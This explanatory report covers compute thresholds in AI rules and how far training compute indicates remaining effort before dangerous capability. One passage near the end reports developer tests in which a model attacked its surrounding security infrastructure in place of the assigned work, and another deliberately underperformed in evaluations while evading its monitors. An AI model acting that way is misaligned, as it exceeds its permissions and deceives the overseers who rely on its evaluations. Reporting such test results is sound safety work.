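# Compute thresholds in AI rules and the remaining training effort before dangerous capability

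## Training compute, model size and what "remaining effort" means

A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations a developer can use to train an AI model before legal duties apply. Those duties are typically to notify a government, test the model and guard it against theft. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and American rules have used 10^26. Regulators favor compute as a measure because developers can estimate it before a model exists, and because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable.

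These rules address concerns about large-scale harm, so someone who learns that a model took 10^25 operations to train will want to know how much more training it would need before it could cause such harm. This remaining effort is much harder to determine than the operation count.

### Counting the arithmetic

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training sets their values. The developer's software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Meta's Llama 3 models, a token of English averages about four characters (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The model predicts the next token, and the software compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Over trillions of tokens, this takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Each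 is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number performed during training is the model's training compute.

FLOP, a count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations a second. Running for a week at that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Two such chips would take half a week, but the training compute would be the same.

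Amounts of compute vary so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An increase from 10^25 to 10^26 is one order of magnitude. At the chip rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, which they call rather optimistic, that increase would raise the cost from about $7 million to about $70 million.

Developers train AI models in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and picks up most of its knowledge. Post-training covers everything afterwards, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, use tools, write better code or reason at length. Pre-training has usually taken nearly all the compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that one large part of Llama 3's post-training, fine-tuning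 on example answers, used about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. Post-training can take a larger share, though, and they put it at roughly 20% of the training compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, a simple rule gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

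The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter per token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working back through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds 4. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rule this way, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling, still uses the same factor.

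Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's paper, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. If 16,384 chips each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, a rate Meta gives for a cluster of that size, training would take about 67 days without interruption.

The rule leaves out some computation, mainly that needed to relate the tokens in a long passage to one another. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25 for the same model, about 6% more. They also compared two kinds of estimate for 23 models, one based on the model's arithmetic and the other on the number, speed and running time of the chips. The two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference is small compared with the factor of ten between thresholds, but it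 could determine whether a model just under a threshold is counted as over it.

### Why size alone is a poor guide

The parameter count is often the best-known fact about a model, but it is only one of the two factors in the formula for training compute. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists three models with 8 billion parameters each. DatologyAI trained one on 1 trillion tokens, Meta trained another on 15 trillion, and Alibaba's Qwen team trained the third on 36 trillion. Their training compute comes to 4.8 × 10^22, 7.2 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the largest figure is about 36 times the smallest for models of the same size.

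Models of very different sizes can also take the same compute to train. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

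Parameter counts are most misleading for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few of them for each token. The formula has to use only the active parameters, because the rest add no computation. Trinity Large, another model in the *ÜberWeb* list, has 400 billion parameters, almost as many as Llama 3.1 405B, but only 13 billion are active on any token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of Llama's total and less than the total for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

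### What scaling laws claim

Scaling laws are the main reason for treating compute as a sign of ability. Researchers found these regularities by training many models and fitting curves to the results. As parameters, data and compute grow together, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls along a smooth curve called a power law. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by about 11%, provided the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. Estimates of the best division have since changed. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each.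 They tested this by training Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

These laws describe loss, so forecasting a particular skill takes a further step. Meta did this for ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Using runs of at most 10^22 FLOP, plus some data from its older Llama 2 models, it predicted the score of a model trained with almost four thousand times as much compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the prediction was only slightly too low. That is impressive, but performance on a science test with an answer key is much easier to predict than the abilities that worry regulators.

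### Dangerous capability and the compute it requires

A dangerous capability is an ability that would let a model cause, or greatly help someone cause, large-scale harm. For example, a malicious person with little training might fail to make a biological weapon using books and search engines, but succeed with a model that plans the work and explains what went wrong. The capability lies in how much the model improves that person's chances, so a model that can only repeat what any library holds doesn't have it.

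In an autonomous cyberattack, a model given little more than a target breaks into a defended computer network, spreads through it and does serious damage without a person directing the steps. Because no human makes up for the model's weaknesses, success depends heavily on whether it can stay on task through a long series of actions and recover when one fails. Heim and Koessler class automated hacking as dual-use because defenders can also put the same skill to good use.

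A claim that a model is "close to dangerous" means little unless the dangerous capability is specified, because there is no particular reason to expect both capabilities to appear at the same amount of training. The compute needed also depends on the type of model. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict protein structure, generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that data quality matters much more for them.

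The required compute for a dangerous capability is the least training compute that would produce it from scratch with the methods available at a given date. This figure falls over time as methods improve, so researchers who want to compare runs from different years use "effective compute", which adjusts for such gains. Kaplan and colleagues define a similar quantity, C_min, as the minimum compute needed to reach a given loss. But loss is a single number that developers can track during training, and it falls smoothly. It takes elaborate testing to establish whether a model can run a cyberattack, and no formula like the one for loss converts the result into FLOP.

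The word "least" also matters, because developers often use more training compute than the minimum. Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 models for much longer than is compute-optimal because doing so produces a better model for a given running cost. A larger model could have reached the same loss with less training compute.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

No AI law appears to define how much training separates a model from danger, and researchers have no settled term for it. As a working definition, remaining training effort is the further training compute needed to take a given starting point, such as an existing model, to a given dangerous capability. It needs keeping apart from two other amounts, and letters help:

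- S is the compute already spent on an existing model. Thresholds count this.
- R is the compute required from scratch for the capability, with today's methods.
- F is the further compute required from the existing model, which is its remaining training effort.

The tempting move is to subtract, so that a model with 40% of the required compute behind it would have 60% to go. Subtraction gives only a lower limit. Suppose F were smaller than R − S. A developer could then repeat the model's whole history, including the extra training, and reach the capability for less than R in total. That is impossible, because R is by definition the least that will do. There is also an upper limit, since a developer can always abandon the model and start afresh at a cost of R. Together:

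R − S ≤ F ≤ R

This assumes that all three figures count the same kinds of work, and that the methods and data behind the existing model are still available. When S is tiny compared with R, the limits are close together. For example, if the existing model used 1% of the required compute, between 99% and 100% remains. The limits move apart as S approaches R, which is the situation regulators most want to understand. Once S reaches R, the remaining effort could be anything from almost nothing to a complete new training run.

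The gap can be wide. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that training a model from scratch that can carry out cyberattacks autonomously requires 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute already spent (S) | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Compute required from scratch (R) | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Further compute required (F) | 2 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^25 |

Developers trained two models with the same amount of compute, and neither model can yet carry out the attack. Model A is large, and its training data was broad and included plenty of computer code. It lacks only practice at acting over many steps, which post-training can supply for 1% of the original compute. Model B is small, and its very long training run used text with hardly any code. More training now improves it so slowly that starting again with a larger model would take less compute. Any threshold based on training compute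 treats the two models alike, even though their remaining effort differs by two orders of magnitude.

Real models show the same pattern on harmless skills. Erben and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuning raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. The starting point can matter as much as the extra training. When Meta ended pre-training with a short period of training on mathematics problems, its 8-billion-parameter model's score on the same test rose by 24%, while the 405-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing, apparently because it could already solve the problems. Chinchilla and Gopher are the closest real match to the invented pair because they had the same compute budget. Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, so only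 Gopher had any remaining effort to reach a score between the two results.

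## What the thresholds in law count and where they are set

Most existing rules set their thresholds by training compute. Some add a company's revenue or the cost of the training run, and a few mention model size. A law that counts only training compute would put Chinchilla and Gopher in the same class, although Chinchilla is clearly more capable. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American threshold of 10^26 also differ in what developers must include in the total, what happens once a model passes it, and which models the drafters had in mind.

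### The European Union's presumption

The AI Act has two levels of rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Every provider of such a model has duties on documentation, transparency and copyright. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on.

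A model belongs to the upper level if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities at least equal to those of the leading general-purpose models. A developer can't settle that comparison before training has finished, so Article 51(2) adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if the cumulative compute used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models and that only a handful of companies develop them.

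Under Article 52, providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. They can then contest the presumption by arguing that this particular model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 in the upper level if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It has to consider criteria that include the training data, the number of users and the model's reach among businesses. The threshold therefore mostly determines whether the provider has to argue against the classification or the Commission has to justify it.

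Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the total includes compute from all activities before deployment that are meant to enhance the model's capabilities, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. So if a developer uses one model to write practice problems for another, the compute used to write them counts toward the second model's total.

Heim and Koessler think it is a mistake to count training compute beyond pre-training. They point out that scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, and that there is no comparable evidence for a combined total. Fine-tuning compute was also small when they wrote in 2024, usually around 1% of pre-training and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. That argument is weaker now, given the estimate of roughly 20% for DeepSeek-R1. They also consider it impractical to measure the total again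 each time another company fine-tunes the same model. A model that uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning is above the European threshold under the Act's count, but would be below it if only pre-training counted.

In July 2025 the Commission added a compute threshold, a hundredth of the systemic-risk one, to help decide which models are general-purpose. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm summary from Technology's Legal Edge, lists three signs: training compute of at least 10^23 FLOP, an ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video, and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. The compute figure isn't decisive here either, because a model below it can still qualify if it is general enough, and one above it can fall outside the definition if it does a single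 job, such as modelling the weather. The guidelines also have a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model.

### The American order that introduced 10^26

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations closes a possible gap, since a developer could in principle train a model with whole-number arithmetic. The AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler recommend the broader wording in case training methods change.

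For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the order set the threshold at 10^23, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Specialised biological tools need far less compute than general-purpose models, so the general threshold would have missed them. Heim and Koessler are unsure that compute thresholds suit biology. There is little research on scaling laws in the field, and training runs are cheap enough that a threshold low enough to be useful could cover many laboratories. By July 2024, researchers had estimated that one biological model was above the lower threshold, while no developer had officially reported a model above the general one.

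The order also required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second. Running constantly at that speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

A company above the model threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. The order didn't require companies to run those tests, but Heim and Koessler argue that it had much the same effect, because a company with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible.

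President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. By then its threshold had become the standard reference for American lawmakers.

### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers foundation models (broadly trained, adaptable models) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 also use 10^26. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports the same figure in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that members of the U.S. House circulated in June 2026.

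The state laws combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. California and New York impose their heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In California, a smaller company that passes 10^26 must still publish basic information about its model and report critical safety incidents. Utah considered a bill, HB 286, with the same two thresholds. It died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House told the majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

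Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI law, but several pending bills set thresholds. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the developer's revenue. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and, on request, hand over code, training data and the model. Nobody could release a covered system without complying, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The reporting duties that Biden's order attached to the same amount of compute were much lighter.

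The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, follows the Californian definition closely. It counts the original run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modification. Above 10^26 it sorts developers by money, measured over the previous three years:

- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a risk framework and hire an independent auditor every year.
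- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A licensed outside body must also assess whether it is managing catastrophic risk adequately.

A developer must meet both financial conditions to enter a tier, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on a model but had no product to sell would stay outside both tiers, however capable the model was. In the sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Franklin, a supporter, defends tying coverage to spending because it confines the bill to "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

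Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead with a revised version of the bill without Obernolte. It would preempt only weaker state laws and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Trahan published a summary on November 19. The full text was still unreleased ten days later, when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described the introduced bill as covering only developers above 10^26. Any bill that the current Congress doesn't pass lapses in early January 2027, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

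Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act sets its thresholds in dollars. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that would cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud-computing prices. A system offered to others is covered only if it also earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. At the optimistic chip price that Heim and Koessler assumed, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test is currently close to the compute thresholds. As chips become cheaper, $100 million will buy more compute, and the bill's effective threshold in FLOP will rise without any amendment. The revenue test seems to exclude a system that is new to the market, even if it is the most capable one available.

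### Thresholds based on model size

Parameter counts also appear in these rules, though never as the main trigger. Under Recital 98 of the AI Act, a model is considered to display significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. Self-supervision means learning from the data itself, as when a language model predicts the next token. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk. The number of parameters comes first on that list, but the annex sets no threshold for it.

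The recital's threshold of a billion parameters and the guidelines' threshold of 10^23 FLOP both serve to identify general-purpose models, but they can classify the same model differently. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP only after about 17 trillion tokens, more than Meta used to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B. DatologyAI's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, is well above the recital's threshold but used less than half the compute set by the guidelines.

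Biden's order also included a size test, defining a "dual-use foundation model" partly as one with at least tens of billions of parameters. This test excluded almost no models that met the 10^26-operation threshold. A dense model with 20 billion parameters would need more than 800 trillion training tokens to reach that total, over fifty times as many as Llama 3.1 405B used. Developers have little reason to train such a small model on that much data.

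A size test alone would be a poor way to decide which models to cover. A threshold of tens of billions of parameters would cover Trinity Large but not Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model, which took more compute to train. For mixture-of-experts models, drafters would also have to decide whether to count all the parameters or only the active ones. Neither the Hawley–Blumenthal bill nor the FRONTIER Act uses model size to decide which systems it covers.

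The table lists the rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Quantity | Number | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | Cumulative training compute | Over 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; duties to notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | In force |
| EU AI Act, recital 98 | Parameters | At least 1 billion | Sign that a model is general-purpose | Explanatory text |
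| European Commission guidelines | Training compute, with type of output | 10^23 FLOP | Sign that a model is general-purpose | Published July 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Training compute | Over 10^26 operations; over 10^23 for biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Training compute; annual revenue | Over 10^26 operations; over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Transparency, incident reports and, for large developers, a published risk framework | In force since January 2026 |
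| New York RAISE Act | Training compute; annual revenue | Over 10^26 operations; over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Similar to California's | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Duties on frontier developers | State law |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Compulsory part in federal testing; no release without compliance | Introduced September 2025 |
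| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Training compute; revenue and AI spending over three years | Over 10^26 operations; over $50 million and at least $1 billion, or over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Published framework and yearly audit; outside assessment for the largest | Introduced July 2026; revision under way |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Cost of training compute; revenue from the system | Over $100 million; at least $500 million | Ability to shut the system down on government order | Introduced July 2026 |

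### Which models each number was chosen to catch

A threshold can be set above, at or below the frontier, the amount of compute used in the largest training runs at the time. Heim and Koessler compare the rules on this basis, using figures for mid-2024.

A threshold above the frontier, then between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, applies only to models that don't exist yet, so it burdens very few companies. It also gives a government early notice of models that may have dangerous capabilities nobody has seen before. The risk is that an existing model, which the rule doesn't cover, turns out to be dangerous. Biden's order took this approach.

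A threshold at the frontier, between 10^25 and 10^26, also covers the leading existing models. Heim and Koessler think this can be justified when those models already show warning signs, since a government may want to check the companies' assurances. They place the AI Act's threshold in this range. By July 2024, one developer had reported a model above 10^25, Inflection-2, and researchers had estimated that GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 also exceeded it.

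Heim and Koessler regard a threshold below the frontier, between 10^24 and 10^25 operations at the time, as very cautious. It leaves a wide margin of safety in case people have underestimated older models, but it burdens many developers whose models later prove harmless. None of the rules aimed at large-scale harm started with a threshold in that range. The Commission's 10^23 is lower still, but it is meant to identify general-purpose models, so it isn't comparable to these thresholds.

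These placements describe the thresholds when governments first adopted them. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. If that pace had continued from July 2024 to December 2026, the frontier would have risen by a factor of nearly 30, to between 3 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^27. The actual runs may have been larger or smaller, but if this extrapolation is roughly right, the frontier had already passed 10^26 when the states and Congress were copying it. In Biden's order, that number identified future models. In the FRONTIER Act, it would also cover models a little behind the leaders, and the Act would rely mainly on its revenue and spending tests to pick out the largest companies.

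The same growth has made the AI Act's threshold a poorer match for the definition in Article 3(64). That definition refers to the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler read as a group that changes over time, while the threshold stays fixed at 10^25 until the Commission changes it. On the extrapolated figures, a new model just above 10^25 would have used perhaps a thirtieth of the compute of even the smaller frontier runs. The law would still presume that it matches the most advanced models, and its provider would have to argue otherwise.

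### Whether any of the texts gives a distance to danger

None of these rules includes an estimate of how much more training a model at the threshold would need to reach a dangerous capability. The AI Act's presumption concerns a model's rank among other models. A new model that matches the leading ones could be far from dangerous if they are all harmless, and a less capable model could still be dangerous if they all are. According to recital 111, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. That is a reasonable aim, but the recital includes no explanation of why 10^25 would achieve it or what level of risk the number is supposed to predict.

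Biden's order came closer to the idea of remaining effort. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model covered models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, and also those that "could be easily modified" to do so. Its examples of such tasks included carrying out powerful cyberattacks and making it much easier for non-experts to create biological weapons. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has similar wording in its definition of artificial superintelligence. A model that someone could easily modify has little remaining effort. Of the two invented models in the previous section, Model A, which needs only 1% more training, would probably qualify, while Model B, which would save almost nothing over starting again, would not. But neither text specifies how much work counts as easy, in FLOP, money or time.

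The FRONTIER Act ties its thresholds to danger more directly. Under the bill, a Commerce Department official must set them to cover the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and no others, although the official could only raise them. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give unpublished help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

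The rest of the bill uses the threshold to select the models that developers must examine, although this wording, taken literally, would make the threshold the point where danger starts. Large developers would have to assess whether each of their models has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, which would be unnecessary if crossing 10^26 operations already established that it did.

The legal texts also don't include the reasoning a reader would need to work out how much training remains between a threshold and dangerous capability. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could leave a safety buffer of about an order of magnitude, because better post-training might later make a model more dangerous than it first appears. If a government had evidence that a certain capability appears at around 10^27 operations, it would set the threshold at 10^26 with this buffer, and a model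 at the threshold would still need about nine-tenths of the required compute. But a government could also arrive at 10^26 by choosing the next round number above the training compute of the largest existing model.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would at least require the Department of Energy to collect some of the missing evidence. The department would have to evaluate the potential of tested systems to "approach artificial superintelligence" and propose ways to monitor computing resources, based on the relationships it observed between those resources and the systems' capabilities.

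## Whether training compute shows how close a model is to danger

The laws leave out the reasoning that would connect 10^25 or 10^26 operations to danger, but defenders of compute thresholds have supplied much of it. Put together from Heim and Koessler's paper, the argument goes like this:

1. Training a model with more compute lowers its prediction error, or loss.
2. A model with lower loss is more capable.
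3. A more capable model is more dangerous.
4. A model below the threshold is therefore probably not dangerous.

Even if the first three claims are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. They would show that extra compute makes a model more dangerous, but not how much compute a particular capability requires. The conclusion depends on it being difficult for a model to become dangerous with less compute. To complete the argument, a regulator would have to show that the threshold is below the least compute that would produce the capability in question with current methods. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, finds no justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 in any of the policies that use them.

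Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates only imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. These imperfections compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each correlation is 0.8, which is high, and that the relationships are linear with independent errors. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, so differences in compute would account for only about a quarter of the differences in risk.

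### From compute to loss

This is the best-supported part of the argument. Scaling laws describe exactly this relationship, and developers rely on them when they plan expensive runs.

Hooker mostly doubts how far scaling curves can be extended. Each data point in a scaling study is a trained model, so researchers often fit their "laws" to fewer than 100 points, and some published results have proved hard to replicate under slightly different assumptions. Small errors also grow as forecasts cover larger increases in compute. Suppose loss is estimated to be proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, but the true exponent could be between −0.04 and −0.06. A tenfold increase in compute would then lower loss by between 9% and 13%, which is precise enough for planning the next run. A thousandfold increase would lower it by between 24% and 34%. Hooker points out that policymakers tend to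 need longer forecasts, which researchers are worst at making.

A new architecture could also replace the curve. Hooker doubts that any prediction based on the methods used before deep neural networks would have held after 2012, when convolutional networks transformed image recognition. Heim and Koessler accept that a similar change could happen again, but they expect it to be gradual.

None of this casts much doubt on the claim that more compute lowers loss when everything else stays the same. But a regulator has to compare models from different companies and years, and their developers use different data and methods. Hooker cites a large body of work in which researchers removed duplicates and poor examples from the training data and trained equally good models on what was left. Training on the smaller dataset takes less compute, so a model can be further below a threshold without being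 any worse.

### From loss to capability

Loss is an average over all the text used to test the model, and most of that text has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. So a model could become much better at a specialised laboratory procedure with hardly any change in its loss.

Hooker argues that scaling up a model mainly improves its handling of rare examples, since small models already learn the common patterns well. She presents this as a sign of inefficiency, because developers use huge amounts of compute to learn a small fraction of the data. But it also gives some support to compute thresholds, because if the knowledge needed to build a weapon is rare in ordinary training data, the models from the largest training runs are the most likely to learn it. A developer could still teach a smaller model the same knowledge by training it on selected texts in which that knowledge is common.

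There is also the problem of apparent jumps in ability, which can occur even when the underlying improvement is smooth. Imagine a cyberattack with 20 steps, in which a single failure ends the attempt:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A tester who recorded only completed attacks would see almost none at an 80% success rate per step, but many at 99%. Heim and Koessler make a similar point about mathematics, where testers usually give no credit for a near miss. In principle, researchers could forecast the jump by tracking a smoother quantity, such as the success rate per step, but Heim and Koessler warn that finding the right quantity is a complex problem. The table also exaggerates how easily a long attack fails, because real attackers can recover from mistakes.

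How well capability follows compute depends heavily on the task. Hooker reports that code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although Heim and Koessler note that performance on some of these tasks improved again with further scaling. The result for code is relevant to cyberattacks, but an attacker must also find a way into an unfamiliar network and avoid detection, and predictable progress in writing code doesn't show that those skills will improve predictably too.

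Hooker's most striking evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose parameters anyone can download. Over about two years, the average score of the best small models, those with 13 billion parameters or fewer, rose from 38.59% to 77.15%. Llama 3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters.

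These comparisons use model size, though, while the laws use compute. Llama 3 8B's long training run took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A 176-billion-parameter model trained on fewer than about 680 billion tokens would take less. So a small model that beats a large one may have had more training compute. Longer training probably also explains some of the rise in small models' scores. The leaderboard is good evidence against parameter thresholds but weaker evidence against compute thresholds. Chinchilla and Gopher are a cleaner comparison because they had equal compute budgets, but the gap in their abilities was modest.

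### From capability to danger

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, gives the usual reasons for expecting more capable models to be more dangerous. Such models could be more useful for cyberattacks and for developing chemical and biological weapons, and they are likely to have dangerous capabilities that nobody has observed in existing models.

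How much harm a model causes also depends on the world around it. Heim and Koessler mention the number, skill and willingness of potential attackers, the strength of the institutions that would have to cope, and whether AI is more useful for attack or defense. Suppose 100 groups attempt a certain attack each year, and a new model raises their success rate from 1% to 3%. That means two extra successful attacks a year. If software companies use the same model to find and fix flaws first, the success rate might rise only to 1.5%, or one extra successful attack every two years, even though the model's training compute is the same.

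Greater capability can reduce some risks. Heim and Koessler observe that more accurate and robust models fail less often, but that there isn't enough data to say whether this outweighs the added risk from people using them more widely and for more important work.

A model can be better at cyberattacks than an earlier one and still behave more safely in tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is considerably better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing the work. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. When testers used tricks to get help with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol 59%.

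These are the developer's own tests, and they don't all favor Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. Even so, a rule that assumed more capable models are always more dangerous would have ranked the two models wrongly on their tendency to attack nearby systems.

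Cohere, an AI company that develops its own language models, argues in a briefing for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), that a model's risk depends on the context in which it is used. It compares measuring AI risk by compute to measuring the danger of electricity by wattage, since the same wattage can supply a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. A model that searches a historical archive can do much less damage than a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes.

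This is persuasive as an argument about risk, since context greatly affects how much harm to expect. Context matters much less for how much further training a model would need, which depends on its capability. A model that can carry out a cyberattack still has that capability when its developer lets no one use it. Hooker objects that a threshold would put two models with equal training compute in the same class even if only one had received safety training. But if that training only makes the model refuse, the two may have the same dangerous capability and differ in how easily someone can use it.

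*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also treats capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. It recommends comparing what people can do with a model against a suitable base case, such as what they could do without it. The definition of the biological capability used here already includes that comparison, so the required compute could change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, if good instructions became freely available elsewhere, a model would have to do more to make a difference.

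### The critics' case

Hooker concludes that current compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's briefing relies heavily on her essay, and she was head of Cohere's research lab, so the briefing is closer to a repetition of her argument than to independent support for it. Cohere also has a commercial interest in how governments regulate its models, but the argument still deserves to be assessed on its merits.

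Hooker's main objection is that a threshold will miss dangerous models while burdening harmless ones. A model can become much more capable through additions that require little or no extra training compute, such as a search tool or room for a longer prompt. Hooker imagines someone putting sensitive biological data in the prompt, which would let the model use the data without having learned it in training. The model's compute count would not change.

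She also objects that the laws count compute for individual models, while people use systems. A company might combine several models, none of them above the threshold, or have several AI agents work together with tools, and the resulting system may be able to do things that no single component can. Hooker also asks whether the count for a mixture-of-experts model should include every expert. That seems a smaller problem, because the developer can count the arithmetic it performed in training. But when a company combines separately trained models, lawmakers would have to choose between counting only the largest model's compute and adding up the compute of all of them.

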